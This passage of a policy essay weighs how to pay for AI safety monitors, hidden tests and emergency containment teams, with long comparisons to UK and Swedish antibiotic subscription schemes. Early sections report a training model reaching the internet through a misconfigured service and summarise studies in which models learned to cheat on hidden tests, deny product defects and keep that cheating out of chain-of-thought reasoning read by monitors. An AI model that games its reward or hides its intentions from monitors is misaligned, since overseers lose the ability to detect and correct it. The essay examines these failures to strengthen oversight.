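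In one case, monitoring led OpenAI to strengthen another safeguard. In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it improved containment. A single case cannot show how often this happens. A funder who pays only for monitors would still make them cheaper relative to everything else, so free monitoring should not count towards a company's duty to contain its models.

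### Using verdicts to train the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. A company can run a monitor throughout this process only to alert its staff, as OpenAI now does for all its frontier training runs. But if the monitor's verdicts become part of the reward, training can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found this for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

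*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) showed that some of this damage can be repaired. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues first trained a small model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the visible tests and for evading a monitor. It learned to write programs that passed those tests but failed hidden ones, and to keep the cheating out of its chain of thought.

Their repair method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the output. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, each followed by a program. The reward for each pair is

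[ log P(program, given its own reasoning) − log(average P(program) over all the reasoning written for that problem) ] / length of the program

Vague reasoning receives little reward because it would fit the other programs just as well. The method focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also limits how much the model can change which programs follow from given reasoning, so the model cannot easily turn ordinary words into a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback on what a monitor would miss.

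| Programming experiment | Before repair | After repair | After repair without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |

Without the limit, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised about five times as many false alarms, and far fewer programs were correct. With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85 per cent of all programs to about 17 per cent. Most of that fall came from the model cheating less, and the rest came from a better detection rate.

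In a second experiment, the researchers used invented documents to teach a larger model to hide product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor that read the model's reasoning. With the repair, the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of false denials, up from 39.5 per cent, and the model denied defects less than half as often.

A model's loss of readable reasoning looks easier to reverse than antibiotic resistance, which can persist after doctors stop prescribing the drug. The damage is confined to one model and its copies, and a company that notices it can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. But the repaired programming model still hid more than 60 per cent of its remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues found that the method also made undamaged models easier to monitor, but they repaired only damage they had caused deliberately. They leave open whether the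 repair would survive further training or new pressure to evade a monitor. Until someone tests that, preventing the damage is safer than relying on a repair.

### What to encourage, what to charge for and what to forbid

Funders should encourage automatic checks on live traffic. These checks cost little and protect outsiders, and ordinary use does not make the monitor less effective. Users should pay nothing or almost nothing for the checks, so someone else has to pay for the computing when an outside developer supplies the monitor.

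Charging per use suits deep investigations and human review, because each additional use can take hours of work or hundreds of dollars of computing. A charge close to the marginal cost would encourage companies to filter out weak alerts first, which they would have little reason to do if these services were free. For serious incidents, a duty to investigate works better than a price, because a company may prefer not to know what its model did to someone else.

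Training on a monitor's verdicts should be restricted by a rule. A general charge per check is a poor substitute because it is the same whatever the company does with the result. Suppose a training run needs a million verdicts. At AWS's 90 cents per 1,000 exchanges, they would cost $900, which would not deter a company that spends millions on the run. A charge of $1 per check would raise that to $1 million, but monitoring ten million live requests would then cost $10 million. The company would probably cut its live checks long before it gave up the training. It could also train on stored verdicts from live traffic at no extra charge.

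A licence term can prohibit the harmful use without changing the price of any other check. It could forbid a company to use a monitor's verdicts, scores or explanations to reward the monitored model or to choose its training examples. It should still let the company run the monitor during training to alert staff. The developer could allow exceptions for research if a second monitor, not used in the training, checks the result.

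Such a term is harder to enforce than a charge, because the developer cannot see how the company trains its models. A company may also break it by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, against its own policy, although it found no clear sign of damage. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) shows that badly specified rewards can also reduce what a monitor catches, so a fall does not prove a breach. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a public indicator for each of five conditions that such monitoring depends on. The indicators could show that monitoring had got worse, but not always why. The licence should therefore also let the developer, or an auditor, inspect records of what went into the training reward.

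Enforcement also depends on who pays the developer. A developer paid by a heavy user, whether per check or through a flat fee, loses income if it suspends that user for breaking the term. The threat of suspension is more credible when a third party pays.

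## Choosing how far payment should depend on use

A payer can tie all, part or none of a developer's income to use. The choice determines who loses money when use differs from the forecast, and often affects what users pay. In the formulas below, q is the number of units used in a year, p is what the developer receives for each unit, F is a fixed annual fee and G is a guaranteed minimum.

### Four forms of payment

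A per-use fee p gives the developer an income of pq from q uses. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, charges this way for Guardrails, a monitor whose price rises with the length of the prompts and replies it checks. A fixed fee F plus a per-use fee gives an income of F + pq, which economists call a two-part tariff when the customer pays both parts. Enkrypt AI's *Comprehensive AI Security Platform*, a set of testing and monitoring tools, costs $25,000 a year plus $0.01 for each unit beyond the included amount. A fixed fee alone gives an income of F, however much the tool is used. A guaranteed minimum G, which Sweden has used for some antibiotics, gives the developer the larger of G and pq.

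An imaginary monitor costs its developer £6m a year for staff and upkeep, plus £0.10 for computing per unit of 1,000 checks. The developer expects customers to use 20m units. At that level of use, each contract in the table would bring in £10m and leave a profit of £2m, but the contracts' profits would differ if use were 50% lower or higher than expected.

| Contract | Income | Profit at 10m units | Profit at 20m units | Profit at 30m units |
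|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 per unit | pq | −£2m | £2m | £6m |
| £8m plus £0.10 per unit | F + pq | £2m | £2m | £2m |
| £10m fixed | F | £3m | £2m | £1m |
| £0.50 per unit, but at least £8m | larger of G and pq | £1m | £2m | £6m |

A per-use fee leaves the developer with all the risk that demand will fall short. The World Bank's *Structuring the PPP Contract*, a guide to contracts between governments and private builders or operators, recommends giving each risk to whoever can best control it or manage its consequences. A tool developer can raise demand by making its monitor easier to install, but can do little if its largest customer builds a monitor of its own. Per-use fees are also risky for customers, who cannot predict their bills. Shimoni's *Despite the chatter, AI pricing is not converging on a model*, a billing company's blog post, gives this as one reason AI vendors increasingly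 combine fixed and variable charges.

In the second contract, the per-use fee equals the marginal cost, so the developer makes the same profit at every level of use. A fixed fee alone gives the developer a reason to prefer less use, since each extra unit costs it £0.10 and brings in no revenue. This problem arises when the monitor runs on the developer's computers. If customers run the software on their own machines, the developer's marginal cost is close to zero, so a fixed fee doesn't create this incentive.

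The guarantee protects the developer from low demand and lets it keep the gains from high demand. At 10m units, customers pay £5m and the guarantor adds £3m. If the three levels of use are equally likely, the guarantee costs £1m a year on average. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2007) found in *The Basic Public Finance of Public-Private Partnerships* that the best contract under uncertain demand combines a guaranteed minimum with a cap on the firm's revenue. Here, a £12m cap would return £3m to the guarantor at 30m units, enough to pay for the guarantee on average.

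A guarantee makes income independent of use only when use is low. Below 16m units, an extra unit earns this developer nothing, and above 16m it earns £0.50. The guarantee would therefore be a poor way to protect a hidden test that sells well, because the evaluator would still profit from selling more attempts.

Guarantees can also outlast their usefulness. The World Bank describes governments that are under pressure to meet renewable energy targets but must keep paying for coal power under old contracts. A funder could likewise end up paying for a monitor that attackers have learned to evade. The guarantee should end if the monitor fails regular tests.

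### What users should pay

Now suppose that demand for the monitor depends on its user price:

q = 40m × (1 − p)

Here p is in pounds per unit, and the developer receives whatever users pay. At £1 nobody uses the monitor, and at zero customers use 40m units. Users gain the difference between what each unit is worth to them and what they pay for it. On a straight-line demand curve, this is the area of a triangle:

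users' gain = ½ × q × (1 − p)

developer's profit = (p − 0.10) × q − £6m

The net benefit is the customers' gain plus the developer's profit. At £0.50 per unit, customers use 40m × 0.50 = 20m units and gain ½ × 20m × £0.50 = £5m. The developer receives £10m, spends £2m on computing and £6m on fixed costs, and makes a profit of £2m. The net benefit is £7m.

At a price of £0.10 per unit, use rises to 36m units and users gain ½ × 36m × £0.90 = £16.2m. The £3.6m they pay exactly covers the cost of computing, so the developer makes a loss equal to its £6m of fixed costs, and the net benefit is £10.2m. At a price of zero, users gain ½ × 40m × £1 = £20m, but the developer spends £4m on computing and £6m on fixed costs with no income, so the net benefit is £10.0m.

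The last column of the table adds a benefit to outsiders of £0.20 per unit used, which comes to £4m at a price of £0.50, £7.2m at £0.10 and £8m at zero. The table also includes a price of £0.32, roughly the lowest at which the developer covers its costs.

| User price | Units used | Users' gain | Developer's profit | Net benefit | Net benefit including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 20m | £5.0m | £2.0m | £7.0m | £11.0m |
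| £0.32 | 27.2m | £9.2m | about 0 | £9.2m | £14.7m |
| £0.10 | 36m | £16.2m | −£6.0m | £10.2m | £17.4m |
| £0 | 40m | £20.0m | −£10.0m | £10.0m | £18.0m |

A developer that set its own price would choose £0.55, close to the top row, and nearly half of the worthwhile checks would never run. If only users benefit, the best price is the marginal cost of £0.10. Cutting the price to zero adds 4m units that cost £0.10 each but are worth £0.05 on average to users. Free use is therefore better than a price of £0.10 if outsiders gain more than £0.05 a unit.

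A guaranteed minimum would not by itself move the monitor down this table, because users who still pay £0.50 will still use 20m units. To increase use, a funder has to lower the user price, and someone then has to cover the developer's loss.

### Who covers the loss

Customers can cover the £6m cost themselves through a two-part tariff. Suppose 60 identical AI companies use the monitor, and each pays a fixed fee of £100,000 a year plus £0.10 a unit. The fixed fees raise the £6m. Each company gains £270,000 before paying the fixed fee, so all of them join, and the net benefit is the full £10.2m without any subsidy.

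The fixed fee can drive small customers away. A company with a quarter of the usual demand would gain only £67,500 before paying the £100,000 fee, so it would leave its traffic unmonitored. The developer could also offer a second plan with no fixed fee and a price of £0.30. The small company would take it and gain about £41,000. A full-sized company would keep the first plan, because it gains £170,000 under that plan and £163,000 under the second.

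Economists studying AI model pricing have found similar menus profitable. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) found that a seller does best by offering a menu of two-part tariffs. Another version of the work, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, has customers commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost. But McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, modelled customers who also differ in how long they will wait, and found that the best price per task does not depend on volume. All of these models maximize the seller's profit, so the resulting prices may not suit a funder who cares about outsiders.

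A government or donor could pay instead. Economists have long debated this idea for railways and power stations, which also cost a lot to build but little for each additional use. Duffy's *The Marginal Cost Controversy in Intellectual Property* recounts how the economist Harold Hotelling proposed in 1938 that taxes should cover such industries' fixed costs, so that prices could fall to marginal cost. Ronald Coase favoured two-part tariffs, in which customers pay a fixed fee plus a charge for each use, and Duffy reports that utility regulators largely came to agree with Coase.

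One objection is that taxes discourage some work and investment. Cutting the monitor's price from £0.32 to £0.10 takes £6m of public money and adds about £1.0m to the net benefit if only users benefit, so the cut is worthwhile only if raising each pound costs the economy less than about 16p. If outsiders benefit too, the cut adds £2.7m and is worthwhile up to a cost of about 46p per pound raised. Going from £0.10 to zero then takes another £4m and adds £0.6m, which is worthwhile only if the cost is below 15p. A small user price may therefore be better than none, even for a monitor that protects outsiders.

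### Charging users more than the developer receives

Some tools need a high user price, because each use damages the tool. The extra money need not go to the developer. Barlow, Morton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal subscription models to pay for antibiotics*, worked this out for a drug whose maker must receive a fixed total:

total payment = lump sum + price per treatment × number of treatments

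If the price rises, the lump sum falls by whatever the treatments bring in. When whoever decides on treatment takes account of every benefit and harm to society, the best price is zero. But a doctor may think only of the patient. If treatment also spreads resistance, a positive price can discourage the uses that do more harm than good. (Barlow and colleagues measure the price and the benefits relative to an alternative drug.)

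Their example, loosely based on gonorrhoea in England, has 70,936 possible patients, a total payment of £10m and an average benefit to the patient of £916. If nearly every treatment also benefits society, the best price is zero. If the benefit to society averages zero because the drug needs conserving, the best price is about £916 and half the patients receive it. Those treatments would bring in about £32.5m, so the maker would have to hand back £22.5m to keep its total at £10m. Barlow and colleagues point out that the funder could instead pay the maker a flat subscription and itself charge hospitals the £916.

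A funder could pay for a hidden test in the same way, with a fixed fee for the evaluator and a charge to AI companies for each attempt.

### Use as evidence of value

The main objection to decoupling is that it discards information. When customers buy a tool, they show that it is worth at least its price to them. A funder who pays a fixed fee has to judge the tool's value some other way, and may keep paying for one that nobody wants. Coase (1970) makes this point about subsidised utilities in *The Theory of Public Utility Pricing and Its Application*, arguing that people forecast demand more carefully if a market will later test whether customers will pay the full cost.

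Weyl and Tirole (2012), in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*, turned the objection into a model. Each possible innovation has a market size σ, which is its use at a price of zero, and a quality m, which measures how much users are willing to pay. It also has a development cost, and only the innovator knows all three figures beforehand. Demand is

q = σ × Q(p/m)

where Q is a demand curve that all the innovations share. The value of an innovation to society is proportional to σ × m, so a funder needs to know both. A flat prize ignores both. A reward based on use at a very low price reveals σ but says nothing about m.

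To see what can go wrong, suppose another developer proposes a filter to stop chatbots from writing scam messages. It has the same costs as the monitor, and for now we count only the benefits to its users. Many companies would switch it on, but none would pay more than £0.20 a unit. At a price of £p a unit, demand is 80m × (1 − p/0.20).

| | Monitor | Scam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Units used at £0.10 | 36m | 40m |
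| Users' gain at £0.10 | £16.2m | £2.0m |
| Net benefit at £0.10 | £10.2m | −£4.0m |
| Highest profit before fixed costs | £8.1m | £1.0m |

The scam filter is not worth its £6m of fixed costs, but at a user price of £0.10 it looks more successful than the monitor. A fund that paid developers £0.17 a unit on top of the user price would give the filter's developer £6.8m, enough to cover those costs and build it. In an ordinary market the filter could earn at most £1.0m before fixed costs and the monitor £8.1m, so nobody would build the filter.

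Weyl and Tirole let the reward depend on q^(1−α) × p^α, where q is use, p is price and the funder chooses α. At α = 0 only use counts, and the developer charges nothing. At α = ½ price and use count equally, so the developer maximises revenue by charging the full monopoly price. This also maximises profit, because marginal cost is zero in their model. On a straight-line demand curve like the monitor's, the developer charges 2α times the monopoly price. The monitor earns a larger reward than the filter once α exceeds about 0.30, where the monitor's price is about 60 per cent of the monopoly level.

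Weyl and Tirole's main result is that the best α is always below ½, and above zero unless a flat prize for every innovation would do more good than harm. Raising the price slightly above zero loses only uses worth almost nothing, but it begins to separate valuable products from merely popular ones. Near the monopoly price, rewards already match value closely, so a further rise adds almost no information and still puts users off. The best price is higher when developers respond strongly to rewards, and when products with the same revenue differ widely in whether they earn it from high prices or wide use. Weyl and Tirole cite a calibration for Apple's App Store that put α at about 0.44.

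This favours partial decoupling, with a fixed payment to help cover development costs and some income from sales at a price users will notice. A per-use payment from a third party would not replace these sales if users pay nothing, because it rewards only market size. The blog Antibiotics – The Perfect Storm (2017) argues that a company that doesn't need sales has little reason to teach doctors to use its drug properly. Customers of an AI monitor may need similar help.

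Getting this information can cost little. If the funder charges £0.20 per unit for the monitor instead of £0.10, use falls from 36m to 32m units and the net benefit falls only from £10.2m to £10.0m. At the same price, use of the scam filter falls to zero. The two-part tariff costs even less because the price of an extra check stays at marginal cost. Companies would pay £6m in fixed fees for the monitor, but they could not gain enough from the filter to do so.

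### When use is a poor guide

In Weyl and Tirole's model, a product's value to society equals its value to its users. For the scam filter, this leaves out the people who would have received the scams. If they gain £0.20 for each unit used, the filter's net benefit at a price of £0.10 rises from −£4m to £4m. At a price of zero, customers use 80m units and gain £8m, while outsiders gain £16m. Computing and fixed costs are £14m, so the net benefit is £10m. The market test was right to reject the filter when only users counted, but it would still reject it with these outside benefits, which make the filter very worthwhile.

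Benefits to outsiders also make the information more expensive. When they are included, raising the monitor's price from £0.10 to £0.20 reduces net benefit by £1.0m instead of £0.2m, because fewer checks also mean less protection for outsiders. A funder could cut that loss to about £0.1m by charging the higher price to only a tenth of customers, chosen at random. Weyl and Tirole suggest random and regional price differences as ways to learn more about demand, though they had worked out the effects only for particular demand curves.

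Direct measurement can replace some of this information. Weyl and Tirole think prizes suit medicines better than software, because clinical trials can show how much good a drug does for each patient. Safety tools fall in between. A funder can measure how many attacks a monitor catches and how many harmless requests it flags, but customers know better whether it is slow or difficult to install. The funder also has to estimate how much harm a caught attack would have done to outsiders, which neither sales nor detection rates show.

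Use is an even worse guide for tools held in reserve. An emergency team that can contain an AI system after an escape might cost £2m a year to keep ready. If there is a 1 in 20 chance each year of an incident in which it would prevent £100m of harm, the team is worth £5m a year on average, although in most years nobody calls it. If it were paid only per use, it would have to charge £40m a call to cover the cost of staying ready, and a company facing that bill might try to handle the incident alone. PPP Certification's *Availability Payments*, part of a training guide on public contracts, recommends paying for availability when people must be able to use a service but the amount of use is not itself an aim. For the emergency team, that means a fixed fee, with regular drills to check that the team is ready.

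If a law requires companies to use a tool, high use shows only that they are obeying the law. Suppose companies had to run all 40m units of the monitor's checks and had no other supplier. The developer could charge £1 a unit and take £40m against costs of £10m, and the sales figures would look excellent, so a regulator or a competitive tender would have to set the fee. Where companies can choose among approved tools, their choices are some evidence of the tools' value, but they may just prefer the cheapest or the least demanding.

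Heavy voluntary use can also mislead, because a subsidy can create some of the demand that seems to justify it. Duffy gives the example of a subsidised railway. People who expect cheap fares move far from the city and then rely on the trains, although many would have lived closer if they had expected to pay the full cost. Similarly, an AI company with free monitoring might release an agent with wide access to its customers' accounts and rely on constant checks, when a more limited agent would have needed far fewer.

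### Matching the payment to the tool

Payment by volume makes most sense when the payer wants as much use as possible. PPP Certification gives public transport as an example, and hospital buildings as a case where payment should depend on quality and availability instead. It also suggests mixing the two, with a smaller payment linked to volume. The World Bank lists the shadow toll, in which the government pays a road operator for each vehicle, as a way to reward volume without charging users. A shadow toll for safety checks would need protection against fraud, because a developer that is paid more than its marginal cost for each free check can profit from pointless ones.

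Some tools fit more than one row of the table below. For example, if the law requires companies to take a hidden test, the evaluator's payment method should be chosen to limit reuse of the test, and the regulator should still control what the evaluator charges.

| Tool | Payment to the developer | What users pay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established tool with competing suppliers and little effect on outsiders | Per-use fee | The market price | Sales are a good guide to value |
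| Monitor that mainly benefits its users | Fixed fee plus per-use fee, both from customers | An annual fee plus about the marginal cost | Covers fixed costs without discouraging checks |
| Monitor that protects outsiders and runs on the developer's computers | Fixed fee plus the marginal cost of each use, mostly from a third party | Nothing or very little per check | Users undervalue the checks |
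| Monitor that customers run on their own computers | Fixed fee | Nothing per check to the developer | Extra use costs the developer almost nothing |
| New monitor with very uncertain demand | Guaranteed minimum with a cap, for a limited period | A per-use fee | Shares the risk and still tests demand |
| Hidden test with items that are expensive to replace | Fixed fee | A charge per attempt, paid into a fund for new items | The evaluator should not profit from reuse |
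| Specialist investigation or human review | Fixed fee to keep staff available, plus a per-use fee | About the marginal cost | Each use takes scarce staff time |
| Emergency tool or team | Fixed fee that depends on passing drills, plus the cost of each call | Nothing, or the cost of the call | Its value lies in being ready |
| Tool that companies must use by law | Fixed or per-use fee set by a regulator or a tender | A regulated price | Use does not show value, and users cannot refuse a high price |

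## Fixed fees for new antibiotics

In July 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England began paying two drug companies a fixed annual fee for one antibiotic each, regardless of how much hospitals used. *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), calls the contracts a global first. NICE advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost. Each use of an antibiotic can make later uses less effective, which gave the NHS a reason to separate payment from use. A funder of hidden tests would have the same reason.

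### Why payment per dose fails for a reserve drug

Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve while older ones still work. This is called antibiotic stewardship, the practice of limiting prescriptions so that the drugs stay effective. A good new antibiotic therefore sells poorly in its first years. By the time resistance makes it essential, its patent may have expired, allowing other companies to sell copies.

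Suppose that doctors give a new antibiotic to 300 patients a year for ten years, while the patent lasts, and to 3,000 a year for the next ten. The inventor sells only 3,000 of the 33,000 courses, or 9 per cent. At £4,000 a course, it earns £12m, far less than a new drug costs to develop. By contrast, a typical new drug delivers 59 per cent of its value to the health system in its first ten years, according to evidence cited in *Missing Pieces of the Puzzle to Address Market Failures for Antibiotics* (Hawkins, Towse and Adler, 2025).

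The inventor could promote the drug harder, which would speed up resistance. It could also raise the price, but to collect £100m from 3,000 courses it would have to charge over £33,000 for each. Hospitals would then have a reason to give cheaper, older drugs to patients who need the new one.

An inventor paid per dose also earns nothing for keeping a drug available in case resistance suddenly gets worse. Hawkins and colleagues compare having the drug available to having a fire service, which a town needs even in a year without fires.

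### How the UK scheme works

The two 2022 contracts were a pilot. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out the larger scheme that follows, in which all four UK nations can buy through a single tender.

To be eligible, a drug must work against bacteria on the World Health Organization's priority list, and the main targets are those the list rates as critical. It must also be new to the UK market or close to approval, although the first round was open to older drugs that had met the pilot's criteria. The company must show that it is financially sound and that its factories meet environmental standards, since waste from making antibiotics can breed resistance. It must also accept the standard contract before anyone scores its drug.

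A panel of experts convened by NICE then awards points for the evidence the company submits. The drug is placed in one of four bands based on its total score.

| Band | Share of the maximum score | Annual fee in England |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breakthrough | 80% or more | £20m |
| 2. Critical | 70–79% | £15m |
| 3. Priority | 60–69% | £10m |
| 4. Important | 50–59% | £5m |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own fees. A drug that scores below 50 per cent gets no contract, and its maker can sell it in the usual way.

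The bottom band is for drugs with fairly low clinical value that are still worth controlling. The NHS pays for these partly to remove the company's reason to sell more. Because the bands are wide, a small difference in judgement can also change the payment by a large amount. A drug that scores 80 per cent instead of 79 earns £5m a year more, or £75m over 15 years. The panel meets in private and nobody outside it can comment on its recommendations, although the NHS intends to publish the scores and reasons after it awards the contracts.

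Contracts run for three years at first. The NHS can extend them by up to three years at a time, to a maximum of 15, and intends to stop extending them when the drug loses its patent or other legal protection from copies. During the contract, it can move the drug up or down a band, or end the contract if the drug is no longer worth the fee. The company's income can therefore change with the drug's value to the NHS, but not with the number of packs sold.

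A supplier paid only a fixed fee can lose money on each extra unit it provides, as with the imaginary monitor in the previous section. Under its contract, the NHS therefore requires the company to guarantee supply and measures whether it meets that guarantee.

The terms also bar companies from linking the pay of their sales staff to antibiotic sales. Without this rule, a sales representative on commission would still gain from every extra pack, even if the employer, on a fixed fee, did not. Promotion must be informative and educational, and companies must keep the NHS up to date on what they plan to do during the year.

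### The wait for the first awards

NHS England opened the tender in August 2024, valued it at £1.896bn and planned for contracts to start on 1 April 2026 (NHS England, 2024). At the English rate, that sum would pay for about six top-band drugs for 15 years.

NHS England expected the process to take six to eight months from the advertisement to signed contracts. But in June 2026, nearly two years after the tender opened, NICE still had final evaluations to carry out, according to a notice republished by Stotles, a procurement data company. *Antimicrobials* (Hodgson, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament from the same month, gave November as the likely date for awards and the first quarter of 2027 for the start of contracts.

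It is unclear whether the NHS met the November date. It appears not to have announced any winners by 5 December 2026. Companies have up to 30 days to accept an offer, so the NHS may have made offers that are not yet public.

### Tying the fee to the drug's value

In the pilot, NICE measured value in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in poorer health. A NICE committee estimated each drug's value to the NHS over 20 years, then assigned at least 60 per cent of that value to the first ten years, when the company would hold the patent. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the committee chose this share to strengthen the incentive for companies.

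Leaving out the adjustment for money arriving later, and valuing each QALY at £20,000, the fee would be

annual fee = 0.6 × QALYs over 20 years × £20,000 / 10

In this simplified version, a drug would need to provide about 8,300 QALYs to justify £10m a year, the most the NHS would pay for one drug in the pilot. That limit was based on an estimate of the UK's fair share of the global cost of developing an antibiotic.

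Much of an antibiotic's value goes to people who never take it. NICE's committee considered five such benefits:

- Spectrum: a drug aimed at few kinds of bacteria can replace one that promotes resistance in many.
- Transmission: curing one patient quickly can stop an infection from spreading.
- Enablement: surgery and chemotherapy are safer when doctors can treat the infections that may follow.
- Diversity: having several drugs in use puts less pressure on each.
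- Insurance: a working drug is available if resistance suddenly becomes much worse.

Insurance is the hardest to value, because the NHS has to estimate how likely a major rise in resistance is and how much harm it would do. Unlike the other four benefits, it does not depend on how much of the drug anyone uses. One of the pilot drugs was ceftazidime-avibactam, which treats serious infections that resist other antibiotics. The committee saw scenarios with a 1 per cent chance of a major resistance event within ten years. If the event happened, the drug could be worth as much as 5,839 QALYs. Hawkins and colleagues use these figures to calculate the most that insurance could add to the price:

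expected value = 1% × 5,839 ≈ 58 QALYs, or about £1.2m

maximum insurance value = (5,839 − 58) × £20,000 ≈ £115.6m

A payer interested only in averages would pay the £1.2m and nothing extra for insurance. A government might pay more to avoid a disaster, just as people pay more to insure their houses than their average loss from fire, because a fire could ruin them.

How much more is a matter of judgement, and the £115.6m is a poor guide to it. The NHS would have to treat a 1 per cent risk as a certainty to pay that much. The ceiling also barely changes with the size of the risk. If the chance of the event were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the ceiling would be £116.8m. A payer willing to spend three times its average loss would pay about £3.5m in total.

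Money spent on insurance could instead be spent on ordinary treatment. At £20,000 a QALY, £115.6m would give patients 5,781 QALYs, about a hundred times what the drug provides on average in this scenario. The drug also might not work when needed, because bacteria may develop a new kind of resistance. If it had only an even chance of working, all the figures for its benefit would halve.

Hawkins and colleagues use the £115.6m figure only to show how large the effect of including insurance could be. They do not recommend spending that much, or being as averse to risk as that would imply. The government would first have to agree how averse to risk the NHS should be, and Hawkins and colleagues find no clear official position on that.

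### Why points replaced QALYs

The NHS dropped this method after the pilot. The modellers could not fully capture the wider benefits, so the committee had to use its own judgement for the most important part of the value. Companies also found the process slow. NICE describes the points system as "more pragmatic".

Experts helped set the weights through swing weighting, in which they judge how much it would matter for a drug to go from the worst to the best result on each criterion. Criteria where the change matters more get more points. The criteria cover how well the drug works compared with others, whether patients lack alternatives, its pharmacological benefits, and its benefits to the health system. One criterion in the consultation version, NHS England's *Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model*, is whether the drug reduces hospital admissions or shortens stays.

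Points are quicker to award than QALYs are to estimate, but they only rank drugs and don't measure what each one is worth. The NHS could use QALYs to compare spending £20m on an antibiotic with spending £20m on cancer care, whereas under the points system it has to decide separately that the best antibiotics deserve £20m. Hawkins and colleagues support the points system only as a temporary measure, and doubt that it reflects insurance value well. They would return to QALYs once researchers have better estimates of that value.

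### Effects on prescribing

Most of the direct evidence on use comes from a survey. For *Exploring the views of infection consultants in England on a novel delinked funding model* (2023), Baltas, Gilchrist and colleagues contacted all 753 senior infection doctors in English acute hospitals in November and December 2022, five to six months after the fees began, and 235 (about 31 per cent) replied. The doctors reported how often they had used the two pilot drugs, ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol, before and after the change, as well as their use of meropenem, an established antibiotic outside the scheme.

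| Drug | Used at least monthly, before | Used at least monthly, after | Never used, before | Never used, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 34.0% | 36.2% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Cefiderocol | 11.1% | 15.3% | 44.7% | 36.2% |
| Meropenem | 99.6% | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the increase for cefiderocol was statistically significant. It may have little to do with the payment method, because many of these doctors were unfamiliar with cefiderocol and its use could have grown anyway. The doctors were also answering from memory, and more than 40 per cent had not heard of the new payment scheme.

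A larger concern is that about 42 per cent of doctors planned to give the drugs before laboratory tests had identified the infection, nearly always because the patient had risk factors for resistance. That can be right for a very ill patient, but it also means giving a reserve drug to some people who turn out not to need one.

Nearly all the doctors (98.7 per cent) thought that an infection specialist should have to approve each prescription. Among measures for controlling use, they rated a specialist pharmacy team highest (4.36 out of 5), followed by prior approval (4.22). A fixed fee removes the company's reason to push for more prescriptions, but the hospital still has to decide which ones to allow.

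Using hospital records to compare the pilot drugs with similar drugs outside the scheme would give better evidence than doctors' memories. Simply comparing use before and after the fees began in July 2022 could mislead. EMJ's *Emerging Resistance to Newest Antibiotic Ceftazidime/Avibactam* reports that use of that drug had been growing in England since its launch in 2017.

National totals are even less helpful, because two rarely used drugs could hardly have caused the changes in them. Total antibiotic use in the NHS fell by 10.7 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while the number of resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8 per cent, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025*.

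### What hospitals themselves paid

Although the companies' income was fixed, hospitals had to pay for the drugs. *P25 Ceftazidime/avibactam and cefiderocol use in adults in a South London Trust* is a conference abstract about one group of London hospitals in the second half of 2022. It puts the discount at 19 to 33 per cent and notes that hospitals still bore most of the cost.

Other accounts suggest a bigger change. Baltas and colleagues expected the two drugs to be significantly more affordable for hospitals than other new antibiotics. Hawkins and colleagues argue that decoupled payment removes hospitals' financial reason to choose a cheaper, older drug. That would be true if hospitals paid little or nothing per pack. But with a 33 per cent discount, they would pay £670 for a quantity that used to cost £1,000, and choosing an older drug at £100 would still save them £570.

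The London figures are the most specific, but they cover one group of hospitals, and none of these accounts shows what a pack cost across England. The accounts suggest that the NHS stopped tying the companies' income to use, but that what hospitals paid still depended on use, though less than before.

Any discount works against the aim of saving the drugs for later. In the survey, 46 per cent of doctors called cost an important factor in choosing an antibiotic. Baltas and colleagues warn that hospitals may choose the two discounted drugs when another drug would be better. For one group of resistant infections, ceftazidime-avibactam, one of the two, has led to more new resistance than a rival drug outside the pilot.

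The NHS could have avoided this by paying the companies a flat fee and charging hospitals a high price itself, the arrangement Barlow and colleagues described. But a high price can also deter hospitals from giving the drug to patients who need it. Requiring a specialist's approval is a better way to identify those patients.

### Sweden's guarantee and schemes elsewhere

Sweden's pilot, which ran from 2020 to 2022, had the more modest aim of keeping existing antibiotics available. Sweden is a small market, and antibiotics that doctors keep in reserve sell so little there that companies may not bother to supply them. Hospitals still paid for each pack, but if a drug's sales fell short of a guaranteed minimum of about SEK 4m a year (roughly £300,000), the state paid the difference. In return, the company kept stock ready for quick delivery. The company could still gain from selling more once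 sales passed the minimum, though sales of a reserve drug may never reach it.

Even the lowest English band of the UK scheme pays about three times as much per inhabitant as the Swedish guarantee. But a company that has already developed a drug needs only enough to cover the cost of supplying it, so a small guarantee can secure supply even if it is too small to pay for research.

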